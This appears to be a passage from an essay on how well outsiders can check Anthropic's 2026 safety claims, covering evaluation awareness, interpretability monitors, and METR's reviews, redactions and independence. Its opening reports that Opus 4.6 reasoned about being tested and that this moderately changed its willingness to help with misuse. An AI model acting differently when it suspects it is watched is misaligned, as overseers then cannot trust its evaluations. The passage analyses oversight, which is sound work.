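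The problem grew during 2026. In February, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 reasoned about being tested about as often as Opus 4.5 did, and that this had a moderate effect on its behaviour, mainly on its willingness to help with misuse. Anthropic thought its improved tests, interpretability tools and observations of real use were enough to compensate. By November, suspicion of being tested was more common, and the behavioural tests needed more support from interpretability and observations of real use.

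Interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, might reveal whether it behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), published on December 3 by Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult, so the team will concentrate instead on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has proved more practical, and such tools form the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs on its deployed models. The team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

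This is useful because even an unreliable tool adds evidence if it fails in different situations from the behavioural tests. But it can't replace those tests or provide the direct verification that the induction lacks. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, describes safety as increasingly dependent on people's ability to audit models before use, monitor them during use and investigate incidents afterwards. Anthropic audits models that can suspect they are being tested, and the investigation of the January incident began seven months late.

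### What outsiders could not see

Monitoring might make up for some of this, but METR also had doubts about the monitoring. It reviewed a version of the August report containing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the published report alone would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, and could have learned this only from METR.

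Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither. Its comments led to small changes that didn't affect the conclusions.

In November, by contrast, METR had extensive access to private data for its assessment of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say when they depended on redacted evidence. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have interpreted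 it as METR did.

Redactions don't always make this much difference. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public couldn't. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such statements are valuable, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

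*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR hasn't earned that trust. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. He also says that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw.

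The objection about authority is hard to answer. A nuclear inspector can keep a reactor shut down until independent checks are complete, but METR can only publish its opinion, and in October it needed Anthropic's permission even for that. The objection about independence is weaker in this case, because METR used that permission to call the report far from adequate. Social ties could still affect what METR looks for or how it interprets ambiguous evidence.

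Anthropic has responded to outside criticism by changing its documents and the access it offers. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, then a revised version that Anthropic sent on March 3. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, and again prepared a second review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. Better wording and fuller arguments are improvements, but they don't change the models.

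In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would examine Anthropic's training process as well as its finished models, and report incidents. That could address the main weakness of the October review, which was that it relied only on the company's own report. Embedded evaluators might see a problem between two models that neither the published tests nor the final risk report would reveal. They would also see more that they couldn't publish, so the public would have to rely even more on their judgement.
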